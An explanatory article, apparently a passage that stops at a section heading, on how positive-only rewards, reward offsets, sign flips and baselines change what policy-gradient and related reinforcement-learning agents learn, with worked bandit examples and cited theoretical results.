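# Reward Sign and Offset: How Positive-Only and Baseline-Centred Rewards Change What Agents Learn

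## Rewards, policies and three ways to move the zero

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. Whoever sets up the task chooses the rewards, including which outcome gets a reward of zero.

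Suppose an agent can choose between action X, which gives a reward of 10, and action Y, which gives 11. Choosing X is a mistake even though its reward is positive, because Y would have given more. If we subtract 10.5 from both rewards, X gives −0.5 and Y gives +0.5, but Y is still better by 1. Whether the agent now learns differently depends on where the subtraction happens, on how the agent learns, and on whether its actions can end the task.

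### States, returns and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, described in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step, the agent observes a state s, which describes its situation, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r and enters a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. The reward is a single number computed outside the agent, and the agent cannot change that computation at will.

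Conventions for reward values vary widely. In Sutton and Barto's examples, a chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw; a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it escapes; and a can-collecting robot gets +1 per can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The agent's aim is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return G is the sum of future rewards, each one shrunk according to how long the agent has to wait for it:

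G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two purposes for the discount factor. It keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it gives earlier rewards more weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

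An episodic task, such as a game of chess or a run through a maze, ends at a terminal state and then restarts. A continuing task has no terminal state. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) lists routing internet packets, managing warehouse stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre as examples. Whether a task is episodic or continuing is partly the designer's choice. Sutton and Barto describe two versions of a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The episodic version gives a reward of +1 for every step without a fall, and the continuing version gives −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise. Although the nonzero rewards have opposite signs, the agent does best in both versions by keeping the pole up as long as it can.

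The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse it is than what the policy would get on average. If a task consists of a single choice between X and Y, and the agent chooses by tossing a coin, the state value is 10.5, so X has an advantage of −0.5 and Y has an advantage of +0.5. "Advantage" is also used more broadly for any single reward or return minus a reference value.

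### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest version gives each action a a numerical preference H(a) and turns preferences into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(H(a)) / Σ exp(H(a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions a′, so that the probabilities add up to one. Two actions with equal preferences get a probability of one half each, and if one preference leads by 1 its action gets about 73 per cent. Adding 1,000 to every preference has no effect, as Sutton and Barto point out, because the common factor cancels. Preferences therefore have no meaningful zero. The rewards that drive them up and down are another matter, and the reason is visible in the update rule that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement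 Learning*, named REINFORCE:

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ ln π(a | s)

θ stands for the parameters of the policy, which are the preferences themselves in the simplest case and the weights of a neural network in larger ones. Δθ is the change the algorithm makes to them after one action. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the step size. The reward just received is r, and the baseline b is a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from it. The last term, ∇ ln π(a | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. In tasks with many steps, the return G that followed the action commonly replaces r.

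With a softmax policy, the last term equals 1 − π(a) for the preference of the action taken and −π(a′) for the preference of every other action a′. A positive r − b therefore raises the preference for the action taken and lowers all the others, and a negative r − b does the opposite. The reward appears nowhere else in the formula, so the sign of r − b determines the direction of the change, and its size helps determine how far the preferences move.

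A reward of 10 strengthens the action that earned it if the baseline is below 10 and weakens it if the baseline is above 10. With a baseline of zero, rewards of 10 and 11 both strengthen whatever the agent has just done. A positive-only reward has this effect because it is above zero for every action, good or bad.

Williams's only condition on the baseline b is that it must not depend on the action the agent sampled. It may depend on the state or on rewards from earlier steps. If b meets this condition and all parameters share one learning rate α, the update averaged over the agent's random choices is α times the gradient of expected reward, whatever the value of b.

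### Offset, baseline and sign flip

"Making the rewards negative" or "shifting the rewards" can mean any of three operations. A reward offset adds a constant c to the reward at every step, which changes the task. A baseline subtracts a reference value inside the learning update, which doesn't change the task. A sign flip multiplies every reward by −1. Applying these operations to X and Y gives the following numbers.

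| Operation | What changes | X and Y pay | r − b for X and Y | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | Nothing | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 | Y |
| Reward offset, c = −10.5 (b = 0) | The task | −0.5 and +0.5 | −0.5 and +0.5 | Y |
| Baseline, b = 10.5 | The update | 10 and 11 | −0.5 and +0.5 | Y |
| Sign flip (b = 0) | The task | −10 and −11 | −10 and −11 | X |

The offset and the baseline produce identical updates here only because the task lasts a single step. In a task of 100 steps without discounting, adding an offset of −10.5 to every reward lowers the return by 1,050. A baseline is subtracted from the return once per update, can differ from state to state, and does not change the score the agent earns. If the agent's actions affect the number of steps, the offset also changes the value of those actions, which a baseline cannot do. The terms are easy to confuse because the "OR"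 in the acronym REINFORCE stands for "Offset Reinforcement", which Williams used to mean the reward minus the baseline.

A sign flip reverses the order of the outcomes, whereas moving the zero preserves it. An offset of −20 turns the payments into −10 for X and −9 for Y, so every outcome is now a penalty but Y is still the better choice. A sign flip gives −10 for X and −11 for Y, which makes X better. The agent that takes X receives −10 in both cases, so an observer can't tell from that number alone which operation the designer carried out. Control engineers use costs where reinforcement-learning researchers use rewards, which is harmless because they also minimise where the others maximise. If someone flips the sign but forgets to switch from maximising to minimising, the agent learns to get the lowest return it can on the original scale.

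Multiplying rewards by a positive number k is a milder change because it scales the gaps between outcomes but keeps their order. TU Graz's exercise sheet *RL theory II* (2012) combines this scaling with an offset d and has students derive the new values in a continuing task. Each optimal value V(s) becomes kV(s) + d/(1 − γ), and the best policy stays the same. This result requires k > 0, so it does not cover a sign flip.

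### Why zero can be arbitrary in a task that never ends

The term d/(1 − γ) comes from a short calculation. Add c to every reward in a continuing task with γ below 1, and the return becomes

(r₁ + c) + γ(r₂ + c) + γ²(r₃ + c) + … = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ)

The extra amount does not depend on the state or the action, so every state value and every action value rises by c/(1 − γ) and every advantage Q − V stays the same. In a discounted continuing task, a policy usually counts as optimal if no other policy achieves a higher expected return from any state. Since the offset raises every policy's expected return by the same amount from every state, an optimal policy remains optimal.

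Murphy interprets the discount factor γ as a 1 − γ chance that the interaction stops at each step. The interaction then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and the agent collects an extra c on each one, for an expected total of c/(1 − γ). An offset of 1 adds 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

Sutton and Barto set the proof as an exercise about an agent moving around a small grid. The agent receives a reward of +10 for leaving one special cell, +5 for leaving another, −1 for walking into the edge and 0 for every other move. With γ = 0.9 and an agent that moves at random, the values of the cells range from −2.0 in one corner to 8.8 at the best cell. Adding 2 to every reward changes the reward for walking into the edge to +1, so no move brings a penalty. The corner's value rises to 18.0 and the best cell's to 28.8. The gap between them is still 10.8, and an agent that compares exact values will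 still avoid the edge.

The result is a special case of a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policies unchanged, where s′ is the next state and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. A constant offset c has this form, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the converse. If a transformation based on transitions between states preserves the best policies in every discounted task, it must take the potential-based form, apart from a positive rescaling and a constant, which rules out flipping the reward's sign.

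Three assumptions hold the argument up, and practical systems often violate at least one of them.

The agent must not be able to influence whether or when the task ends, because the calculation assumes that every future contains the same discounted number of steps. If one action leads to a longer episode than another, the agent receives the constant c more times, and this can reverse their ranking. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that when tasks vary in length, an arbitrary constant in a learned reward can determine which policies are optimal, for instance by making it desirable or undesirable to finish.

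The agent must also know its values exactly. A learner starts from estimates, often zero, and has to learn the common amount c/(1 − γ) as well as the differences that matter. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three states in a loop, A to B to C and back to A, where the move from A to B pays 3 and the others pay nothing. At γ = 0.99 the three states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The average reward is 1 per step, and subtracting it from every reward centres the rewards and changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The differences between the states stay the same. With the uncentred rewards, though, a 2 per cent error in a single estimate can hide the gap between A and B. Naik and colleagues also found that shifting a problem's rewards by a constant made standard methods perform much worse.

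Finally, the argument assumes unlimited sampling. It identifies the best policy but not how an agent reaches it. A policy-gradient learner updates from one action and one reward at a time, not from the average update that Williams's theorem describes, and each update changes the probabilities it uses to choose its next action. With a finite number of samples, a learner that strengthens every action it tries can settle on X before it has tried Y often enough to learn that Y gives more reward.

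## What positive-only rewards do to the agent's updates

With positive-only rewards and no baseline, each softmax update raises the drawn action's preference by α(1 − π(a))r and lowers every other action's preference by απ(a′)r. Drawing a bad action therefore never lowers its preference, which falls only when the agent draws another action. Over many draws, a bad action's preference declines only because better actions get larger increases when they are drawn.

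### Rewards of 10 and 11

Suppose again that X gives a reward of 10 and Y gives a reward of 11, and that the agent chooses each with probability one half. The table shows the changes in the two preferences, leaving out the common factor α.

| Action drawn | Change in H(X) | Change in H(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| X (pays 10) | +5 | −5 |
| Y (pays 11) | −5.5 | +5.5 |
| Average | −0.25 | +0.25 |

On average the update is correct, since H(Y) rises by 0.25 and H(X) falls by 0.25. In general, the average change in H(a) is απ(a)(r(a) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy, so H(a) rises for actions with above-average reward and falls for those with below-average reward. But each individual update changes H(Y) by either +5.5 or −5. Both are 5.25 away from the average change, so the noise is 21 times as large as the signal.

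If the agent kept its probabilities at one half and averaged its updates, it would need 441 draws to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the average change at 0.25 but raises the noise to 55.25, and the number of draws goes up to almost 49,000. (A baseline of 10.5 would make both updates exactly +0.25.)

In practice the agent changes its probabilities after every draw, so early draws influence later ones. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent happens to draw X, the worse action, first. The probability of X rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A second X raises it to 82 per cent and a third to 87 per cent. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls this behaviour committal, because the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, regardless of quality.

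A single draw of Y would undo most of the damage, bringing the probability of X back down to just under 50 per cent. The update would be this large because Y has a probability of only 13 per cent at that point, which makes the factor 1 − π(Y) large. But the agent has to draw Y first, and every further draw of X makes that less likely.

### How natural policy gradient can lock in a mistake

Whether the agent eventually draws Y depends on how fast the probability of Y shrinks during a run of X's. Chung and colleagues studied this with natural policy gradient, a variant that allows for the fact that the same change in preferences can have very different effects on behaviour. Raising the lead of one preference over another from 0 to 1 moves the probability by 23 percentage points, whereas raising it from 5 to 6 moves it by less than half a point. Natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying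 the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. For a softmax policy the result is simple. The preference for the action drawn changes by

α(r − b)/π(a)

and the other preferences stay where they are. With exact gradients this method converges much faster than ordinary policy gradient, which is why researchers use it. With one sampled action at a time it has a weakness. The ordinary update shrinks towards zero as the drawn action comes to dominate, because of the factor 1 − π(a). The natural update never shrinks below α(r − b).

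Chung and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns a two-armed bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between the same two actions. The better action has a reward r of 1, the worse one has a reward of 0, and the baseline b is a fixed negative number. With a baseline of −1, r − b is 2 for the better action and 1 for the worse, so the agent makes the same updates as it would with rewards of 2 and 1 and no baseline. According to the proposition, the agent then has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever.

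The proof follows a run in which the agent draws only the worse action. Let pₜ be the probability of the better action after t such draws. Each draw lowers the log-odds of the better action by at least α when the baseline is −1. Starting from equal probabilities, pₜ is therefore at most e^(−αt), which shrinks exponentially. The probability that the agent never draws the better action is the infinite product

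(1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

A product of infinitely many numbers below one can shrink to zero, but it stays above zero if each pₜ is below one and the sum p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + … is finite, as it is when pₜ shrinks exponentially. With a step size of 1, the first five factors are 0.50, 0.88, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99, and the product is about 0.41, so the agent would never try the better action in about 41 per cent of runs.

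Chung and colleagues also simulated the task with a baseline of −1, using 100 runs of 200 steps for each of three step sizes. The agent converged to the worse action in 5 per cent of runs at the smallest step size, 14 per cent at the middle one and 22 per cent at the largest. Larger step sizes made the agent settle sooner, whether on the better action or the worse one.

The problem also occurs with more than two actions. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) restates an earlier theorem for any finite number of actions whose rewards are all above 0 and at most 1. Without a baseline, natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling on suboptimal actions, even if the agent observes each action's true average reward and the only randomness is in which action it draws.

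### Ordinary policy gradient recovers, sometimes very slowly

Ordinary policy gradient does not get permanently trapped this way on these tasks. During a long run of the same action, the factor 1 − π(a) slows the updates, so the probability of choosing another action falls only in proportion to 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the infinite product of the probabilities of repeating the action is zero, and the agent is certain to try something else eventually.

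Chung and colleagues proved (Proposition 4) that ordinary policy gradient converges to the better of two actions with any baseline, provided the step sizes decrease at a suitable rate. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that an agent with no baseline and a small constant learning rate converges to the best of any finite number of actions with different average rewards. Its expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. A follow-up, *Small steps no more* (2025), extends the convergence result to every constant learning rate.

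These results show that positive-only rewards don't always lead a policy-gradient agent to the wrong answer. But "eventually" can be too long to wait in practice. In the example with rewards of 10 and 11 and a learning rate of 0.1, after the agent has drawn X once, the probability that its next 1,000 draws contain no Y is about 3 per cent. With 100 added to both rewards, the theorem still holds, but the first draw of X raises its probability to 99.998 per cent. The probability that the next 1,000 draws contain no Y is then about 99 per cent, and for the next million draws it is still 76 per cent.

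A smaller learning rate helps, and an offset determines how small it has to be. The constant learning rate in Mei and colleagues' proof is

Δ²/(40K^(3/2)R³)

where Δ is the smallest gap between the average rewards of any two actions, K is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. An offset leaves Δ alone and changes R. For rewards of 10 and 11 the formula gives about 0.000007.

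Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, found a much less restrictive condition for two actions with rewards between −1 and 1. They proved that regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best action, grows only logarithmically with time if the learning rate is slightly below the gap Δ. If the rate is slightly above Δ, regret can grow as a power of time on some tasks.

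To apply this to X and Y, we can divide the rewards by 11 and multiply the learning rate by 11, which leaves every update unchanged. The guarantee then covers learning rates up to about 0.008. With rewards of 110 and 111, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.00008. The offset cuts the largest learning rate the theorem covers by a factor of about 100, even though the same action is still better by the same amount.

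Agents can get stuck even without large positive rewards, which are only one source of noise. *Small steps no more* includes an experiment with four actions whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the best policy at a rate of 100, and three in ten were at a rate of 1,000.

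*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) isolates the effect of reward noise. Its continuous-time model leaves out the randomness of drawing actions, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. In the hardest case, two actions are almost equally good and many others are much worse. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it at unequal rates. Unless the learning rate is very small, one of them ends up with nearly all the probability, and which one is random. Regret then grows in proportion to time, and avoiding this requires a learning rate on the order of the squared gap between the two good actions. A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), proves a matching guarantee for the usual step-by-step algorithm. Regret grows logarithmically when the learning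 rate is below roughly the square of the smallest gap divided by the largest gap, with a further logarithmic factor.

Positive-only rewards therefore add to an existing difficulty by making the agent's updates noisier. This noise grows as the rewards get further from zero, even when each action always gives the same reward.

### Updates that multiply probabilities

Some algorithms require positive rewards. One is reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007, building on earlier work by Dayan and Hinton. The agent repeatedly collects a batch of experience with its current policy, then fits a new policy to the actions in the batch, weighting each action by the return that followed it. The weights must be positive because the method treats them as an unnormalised probability distribution.

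With exact values, the fitting step has a closed form, which Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive:

new π(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a)/V(s)

Each update multiplies an action's probability by its value and divides by the average value. Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 2 and start with equal probabilities. The average is 1.5, so one update raises the better action's probability to 0.5 × 2/1.5, or about 0.667. Adding 100 to every reward raises the values to 101 and 102, and the same update then gives 0.5 × 102/101.5, or about 0.502. The better action's probability passes 99 per cent after 7 updates with the original rewards and after 467 with the offset.

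Both versions eventually learn the best policy. Štrupl and colleagues proved that reward-weighted regression converges to the best policy when rewards are strictly positive and the agent knows the values exactly. For a finite number of states and actions, their bound on the speed of convergence depends on the value of the best alternative action divided by the value of the optimal action. An offset moves this ratio closer to 1, from 1/2 to 101/102 in the example, and so slows convergence. In their demonstration on a small grid of four rooms, they gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.001 for every other move, which kept all rewards positive with hardly any offset.

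A real agent learns only from the actions in its batch. Suppose it draws the worse action six times and the better one four times. If the worse action earns a reward of 1 and the better one earns 2, their total weights are 6 and 8, and the fitted policy gives the worse action a probability of 43 per cent. With rewards of 101 and 102, the weights are 606 and 408, and the worse action gets 60 per cent. The offset makes the new policy nearly match the chance proportions in the batch. Over repeated updates, the probabilities can drift, and if a batch contains no examples of an action, the fitted policy gives it a probability of zero and the agent never tries it again.

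Many versions of the method avoid this by weighting each action by an exponential of its return. An offset then multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels. The drawback is that nonlinear transformations of the reward can change which policy is best, as Štrupl and colleagues showed.

Economists and engineers studied simpler multiplicative rules much earlier. In the rule that the economist John Cross proposed in 1973, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and set the step size. After the agent takes action a and receives r, the probability of a rises by r(1 − π(a)), and the probability of every other action a′ falls by rπ(a′). If X pays 0.10, Y pays 0.11 and both start with equal probability, the probability of Y rises by 5.5 percentage points if the agent first draws Y and falls by 5 if it first draws X, as in the softmax example.

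Cross's rule can also settle permanently on X, the worse action. Each draw of X cuts the probability of Y by a tenth, so a run of X's shrinks it exponentially, and the infinite-product argument applies again. A standard diffusion approximation gives about a 29 per cent chance of ending up on X.

Linear reward-inaction automata work in a similar way with feedback that is either success or failure. After a success, the automaton raises the probability of the action it took by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to one. After a failure, it leaves the probabilities unchanged, hence "inaction". Williams pointed out that REINFORCE reduces to this rule with two actions, rewards of 0 and 1, no baseline and a suitable learning rate. If both actions sometimes succeed, each update can only raise the probability of the action taken, so the automaton can settle permanently on the one that succeeds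 less often. A small enough step size makes this outcome arbitrarily rare, but slows learning.

### When bad actions earn exactly zero

In all these rules the reward multiplies the update, so an action that earns exactly zero causes no update, which can be useful. If X pays 0 and Y pays 0.01 under Cross's rule, the gap between their rewards is the same as before, but now only draws of Y change the probabilities, and they always raise the probability of Y. The agent can no longer drift towards X, so its chance of ending up there drops from about 29 per cent to zero.

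The same is true of natural policy gradient in Chung and colleagues' two-armed task. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of zero, drawing the worse action never raises its probability, while drawing the better action always does. The trap appears when a baseline of −1 turns the effective rewards into 2 and 1. No reward is negative in either case, so the difference is whether the worse action's effective reward is exactly zero or above it. Developers who train a language model only on its correct answers use a version of the zero-reward rule.

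A reward of zero keeps the agent from settling on the actions that earn it, but if several actions earn positive rewards, the agent can still settle on the wrong one. In Lattimore's hardest case, the many bad actions earn exactly zero, and the agent settles at random on one of the two good ones.

When two actions are equally good, the average update can still favour the more probable one. Suppose two good actions give a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, while a bad action gives 0 and has the remaining 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so the average softmax update raises the first good action's preference by 0.16α and the second's by 0.08α, which widens the gap between them. Mei and colleagues describe this effect as self-reinforcing. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it, because the average update depends only on the difference between each reward and the average.

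A lack of updates can also prevent the agent from recovering after early losses. To prove that learning rates above the gap can fail, Baudry and colleagues used a task in which the best action pays either +1 or −1, with a small positive average, and every other action always pays 0. If the average is 0.1, the best action pays +1 on 55 per cent of draws and −1 on the other 45 per cent. A run of early losses can push the probability of choosing it close to zero. The agent then almost always draws actions that pay 0. Those draws don't change its preferences, so the best action's probability stays the same until the agent happens to draw it again.

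## What subtracting a baseline changes

With positive-only rewards, a bad action becomes less likely only when the agent samples a different action. If the update subtracts a baseline b from the reward, sampling an action makes it less likely whenever its reward is below b.

### Why the average update stays the same

Williams's only condition was that the baseline must not depend on the action the agent sampled. The proof takes one line. In a given state, the baseline contributes the following term to the average update (apart from the factor −α):

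Σ π(a | s) b ∇ ln π(a | s) = b Σ ∇π(a | s) = b ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all actions. The first step uses ∇ ln π = ∇π/π, so multiplying by π leaves ∇π. It also moves b outside the sum, which works only if b is the same for every action. The rest follows because probabilities always add up to one, so any change that raises some of them lowers others by the same total.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the policy gradient as the covariance between the reward and ∇ ln π when the actions come from the current policy. Adding a constant to either variable doesn't change their covariance, so subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change the policy gradient.

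A baseline that depends on the action can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose b is 9 when the agent draws X, which has a reward of 10, and 11 when it draws Y, which has a reward of 11. Then r − b is 1 for X and 0 for Y. If the two actions are equally likely, drawing X raises H(X) by 0.5 (again leaving out α) and drawing Y changes nothing, so H(X) rises by 0.25 on average when it should fall by 0.25. The agent would learn to choose X, the worse action.

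### Rewards of 10 and 11 with a baseline

With a baseline of 10.5 and equal probabilities, the updates are as follows.

| Action drawn | r − b | Change in H(X) | Change in H(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (pays 10) | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Y (pays 11) | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

With the baseline, either draw gives exactly the average update. Without it, the noise was 21 times as large as the signal. At a learning rate of 0.1, a first draw of X lowers X's probability from 50 to 48.8 per cent with the baseline, but raises it to 73 per cent without one. Adding 100 to both rewards makes no difference if the baseline also rises by 100.

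A baseline of 10.5 removes all the noise only while the two actions are equally likely. Suppose the agent has learned to choose Y 90 per cent of the time. The next table gives the change in H(Y) after each draw for four baselines, with the standard deviation as the measure of noise.

| Baseline | Y drawn | X drawn | Average | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.10 | −9.00 | +0.09 | 3.03 |
| 10.9 (the average reward) | +0.01 | +0.81 | +0.09 | 0.24 |
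| 10.5 | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.09 | 0.12 |
| 10.1 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0 |

The average update is the same in every row, as the proof implies. With any baseline between 10 and 11, every draw moves H(Y) in the right direction. Using the average reward as the baseline does not give the least noisy updates.

### Baselines in common use

The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards. Sutton and Barto's textbook tests it on a bandit task with ten actions. They drew each action's true average reward from a normal distribution with mean +4 and variance 1, and added noise of variance 1 to every reward. Over 1,000 steps, the agent with the running-average baseline learned just as it would have with rewards centred on zero. Without the baseline, it chose the best action much less often at both step sizes tested (0.1 and 0.4).

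This follows from the softmax formula, which gives each of the ten actions a starting probability of 10 per cent. Without a baseline, a single reward of 4 raises the chosen action's probability to 14 per cent at the smaller step size and 35 per cent at the larger one, even if 4 is an average reward for this task.

A running average helps only once it has caught up with the rewards. If it starts at zero and moves 1 per cent of the way towards each new reward, and the rewards average 10.5, it takes about 300 steps to pass 10. Until then the agent strengthens both X and Y.

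A single average can also fail in tasks with several states. Suppose the actions give rewards of 100 and 101 in one state and 0 and 1 in another, and the agent visits both equally often. The overall average is about 50.5, so the agent strengthens everything it does in the first state and weakens everything it does in the second. Using the state value V(s) as the baseline solves this, because V(s) is high in the first state and low in the second, but the agent then has to learn V(s) as well, typically with a second neural network.

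For language models, learning the value of every partial answer is often difficult, so developers commonly sample a group of G answers to the same prompt and compare them with each other. The leave-one-out baseline for an answer is the average reward of the other G − 1 answers. It doesn't depend on the answer in question, so it meets Williams's condition. The group-mean baseline is the average of all G rewards, including the answer's own, and so appears to violate the condition. But as Han and Hu show, the two are almost the same:

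r − (group mean) = (G − 1)/G × (r − leave-one-out mean)

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the leave-one-out baseline gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1/3. Subtracting the group mean instead gives 0.75 and −0.25. This makes every update three-quarters as large, and a larger learning rate can offset the difference.

### The baseline with the least noise

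Researchers long chose baselines to reduce noise. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) treats the baseline as a control variate, a standard tool for estimating averages from random samples. The method subtracts a quantity that has a known average (here zero) and rises and falls with the quantity being estimated, so much of the randomness cancels.

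For a single-step task, the variance of the update depends on b only through the average of (r − b)²‖∇ ln π‖², where ‖∇ ln π‖ is the length of the gradient vector. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the variance-minimising baseline:

b* = E[r ‖∇ ln π‖²] / E[‖∇ ln π‖²]

This is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to draws that move the parameters further. Unlikely actions move them furthest, so their rewards get more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. With two actions, the formula weights each reward by the other action's probability. When Y has a probability of 0.9, b* is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1, the value that removed all the noise in the table.

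Peter Dayan derived this two-action result in 1990, according to *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001). In Dayan's experiments, the resulting baseline worked better than the average reward, which Sutton had proposed in 1984. In 1992, Williams saw no basis for preferring one baseline to another.

Weaver and Tao then gave a reason to use the average reward as the baseline after all, at least in continuing tasks. They proved that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. With little discounting, most of the return that follows an action comes from rewards far in the future, which barely depend on that action. In a test with three states, the constant that gave the most accurate gradient estimates was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, but very close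 to the average at 0.99.

They also trained a controller to push a puck across a flat surface towards a target. The reward was minus the distance to the target, so it was never positive, and without a baseline the controller became less likely to repeat almost everything it tried. It learned more consistently with an average-reward baseline.

Greensmith and colleagues derived the baseline with the lowest variance among those that can differ from state to state, and showed that the average reward can be a worse choice. The extra variance from using any other baseline is a weighted squared distance from the best one. They found a similar result for actor-critic methods, which replace the observed return with a learned value estimate. Even the true value function is not always the best replacement, and in some of their examples a different function reduces the variance to zero without adding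 bias.

Han and Hu argue that the average reward may be far from the optimal baseline for language models too. It minimises variance only if the reward is uncorrelated with ‖∇ ln π‖², which grows with answer length, and length often correlates with reward. If longer answers earn more, the variance-minimising baseline is above the average reward. Han and Hu don't test whether using this baseline would improve training, and the bandit results below give reason to doubt that less variance always helps.

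### Equal noise, different behaviour

The extra variance depends on the squared distance from b*, so two baselines equally far above and below b* give equally noisy updates. Suppose X and Y are equally likely, so that b* is 10.5. With a baseline of 5.5, drawing Y changes H(Y) by +2.75 and drawing X changes it by −2.25. With a baseline of 15.5, drawing Y changes it by −2.25 and drawing X changes it by +2.75. In both cases the average change is +0.25 and the standard deviation is 2.5.

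The two agents nevertheless behave in opposite ways. With a baseline of 5.5, the agent is committal, as it is with positive-only rewards. With a baseline of 15.5, it becomes less likely to repeat its last action, which Chung and colleagues call non-committal behaviour. Drawing Y makes X more likely, but drawing X then shifts probability back towards Y.

They demonstrated the difference with natural policy gradient on a bandit task with three actions, which pay 1, 0.7 and 0. They deliberately chose an unfavourable starting policy, with probabilities of about 0.6 per cent for the best action, 12 per cent for the second and 88 per cent for the worst. At each step they calculated b* for the current policy and used b* − ½, b* or b* + ½ as the baseline. They ran the agent 15 times with each baseline.

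With the lower baseline, the agent quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the one with a reward of 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly, and their paths stayed close to the one the agent would follow with exact gradients. Some runs with b* itself ended on the wrong action. The state-value baseline led to the best action every time, but in a larger set of 40 runs it was much slower than the others.

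The baseline's effect depends heavily on the starting policy. When all three actions started with equal probability, b* and the state value both worked very well, and runs still failed only with the lower baseline. With the higher baseline, every run found the best action, but rewards fluctuated more than with b*. Small learning rates also weakened the baseline's effect. Chung and colleagues also tested ordinary policy gradient, which eventually recovers on these tasks, and some runs with the lower baseline still failed to reach the best action in the time allowed.

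Their Proposition 2 makes the difference precise for natural policy gradient with two actions that pay 1 and 0. If p is the probability of the better action, b* is 1 − p. The proposition covers baselines of the form b* + ε, where ε is a fixed number. After each draw, the better action's lead in preference changes by

α(1 − ε/p) if the agent drew the better action, and

α(1 + ε/(1 − p)) if it drew the worse one.

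When ε is below −1, the second expression is always negative. Each draw of the worse action makes that action more likely by at least a fixed step, and the agent can get stuck on it forever.

When ε is between −1 and 1, the agent converges to the better action. If ε is positive, both changes are positive once p is above ε, so the agent improves on every draw. If ε is negative, convergence is less stable because a single draw of the worse action can undo much of the agent's progress late in training, but the agent always recovers.

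When ε is 1 or more, drawing the better action always lowers the agent's probability of choosing it again. That probability still gets arbitrarily close to 1 at some point, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that it stays there. Baselines with ε = −2 and ε = +2 have the same variance, but only ε = −2 is known to risk locking in the worse action.

### When the least noisy baseline fails

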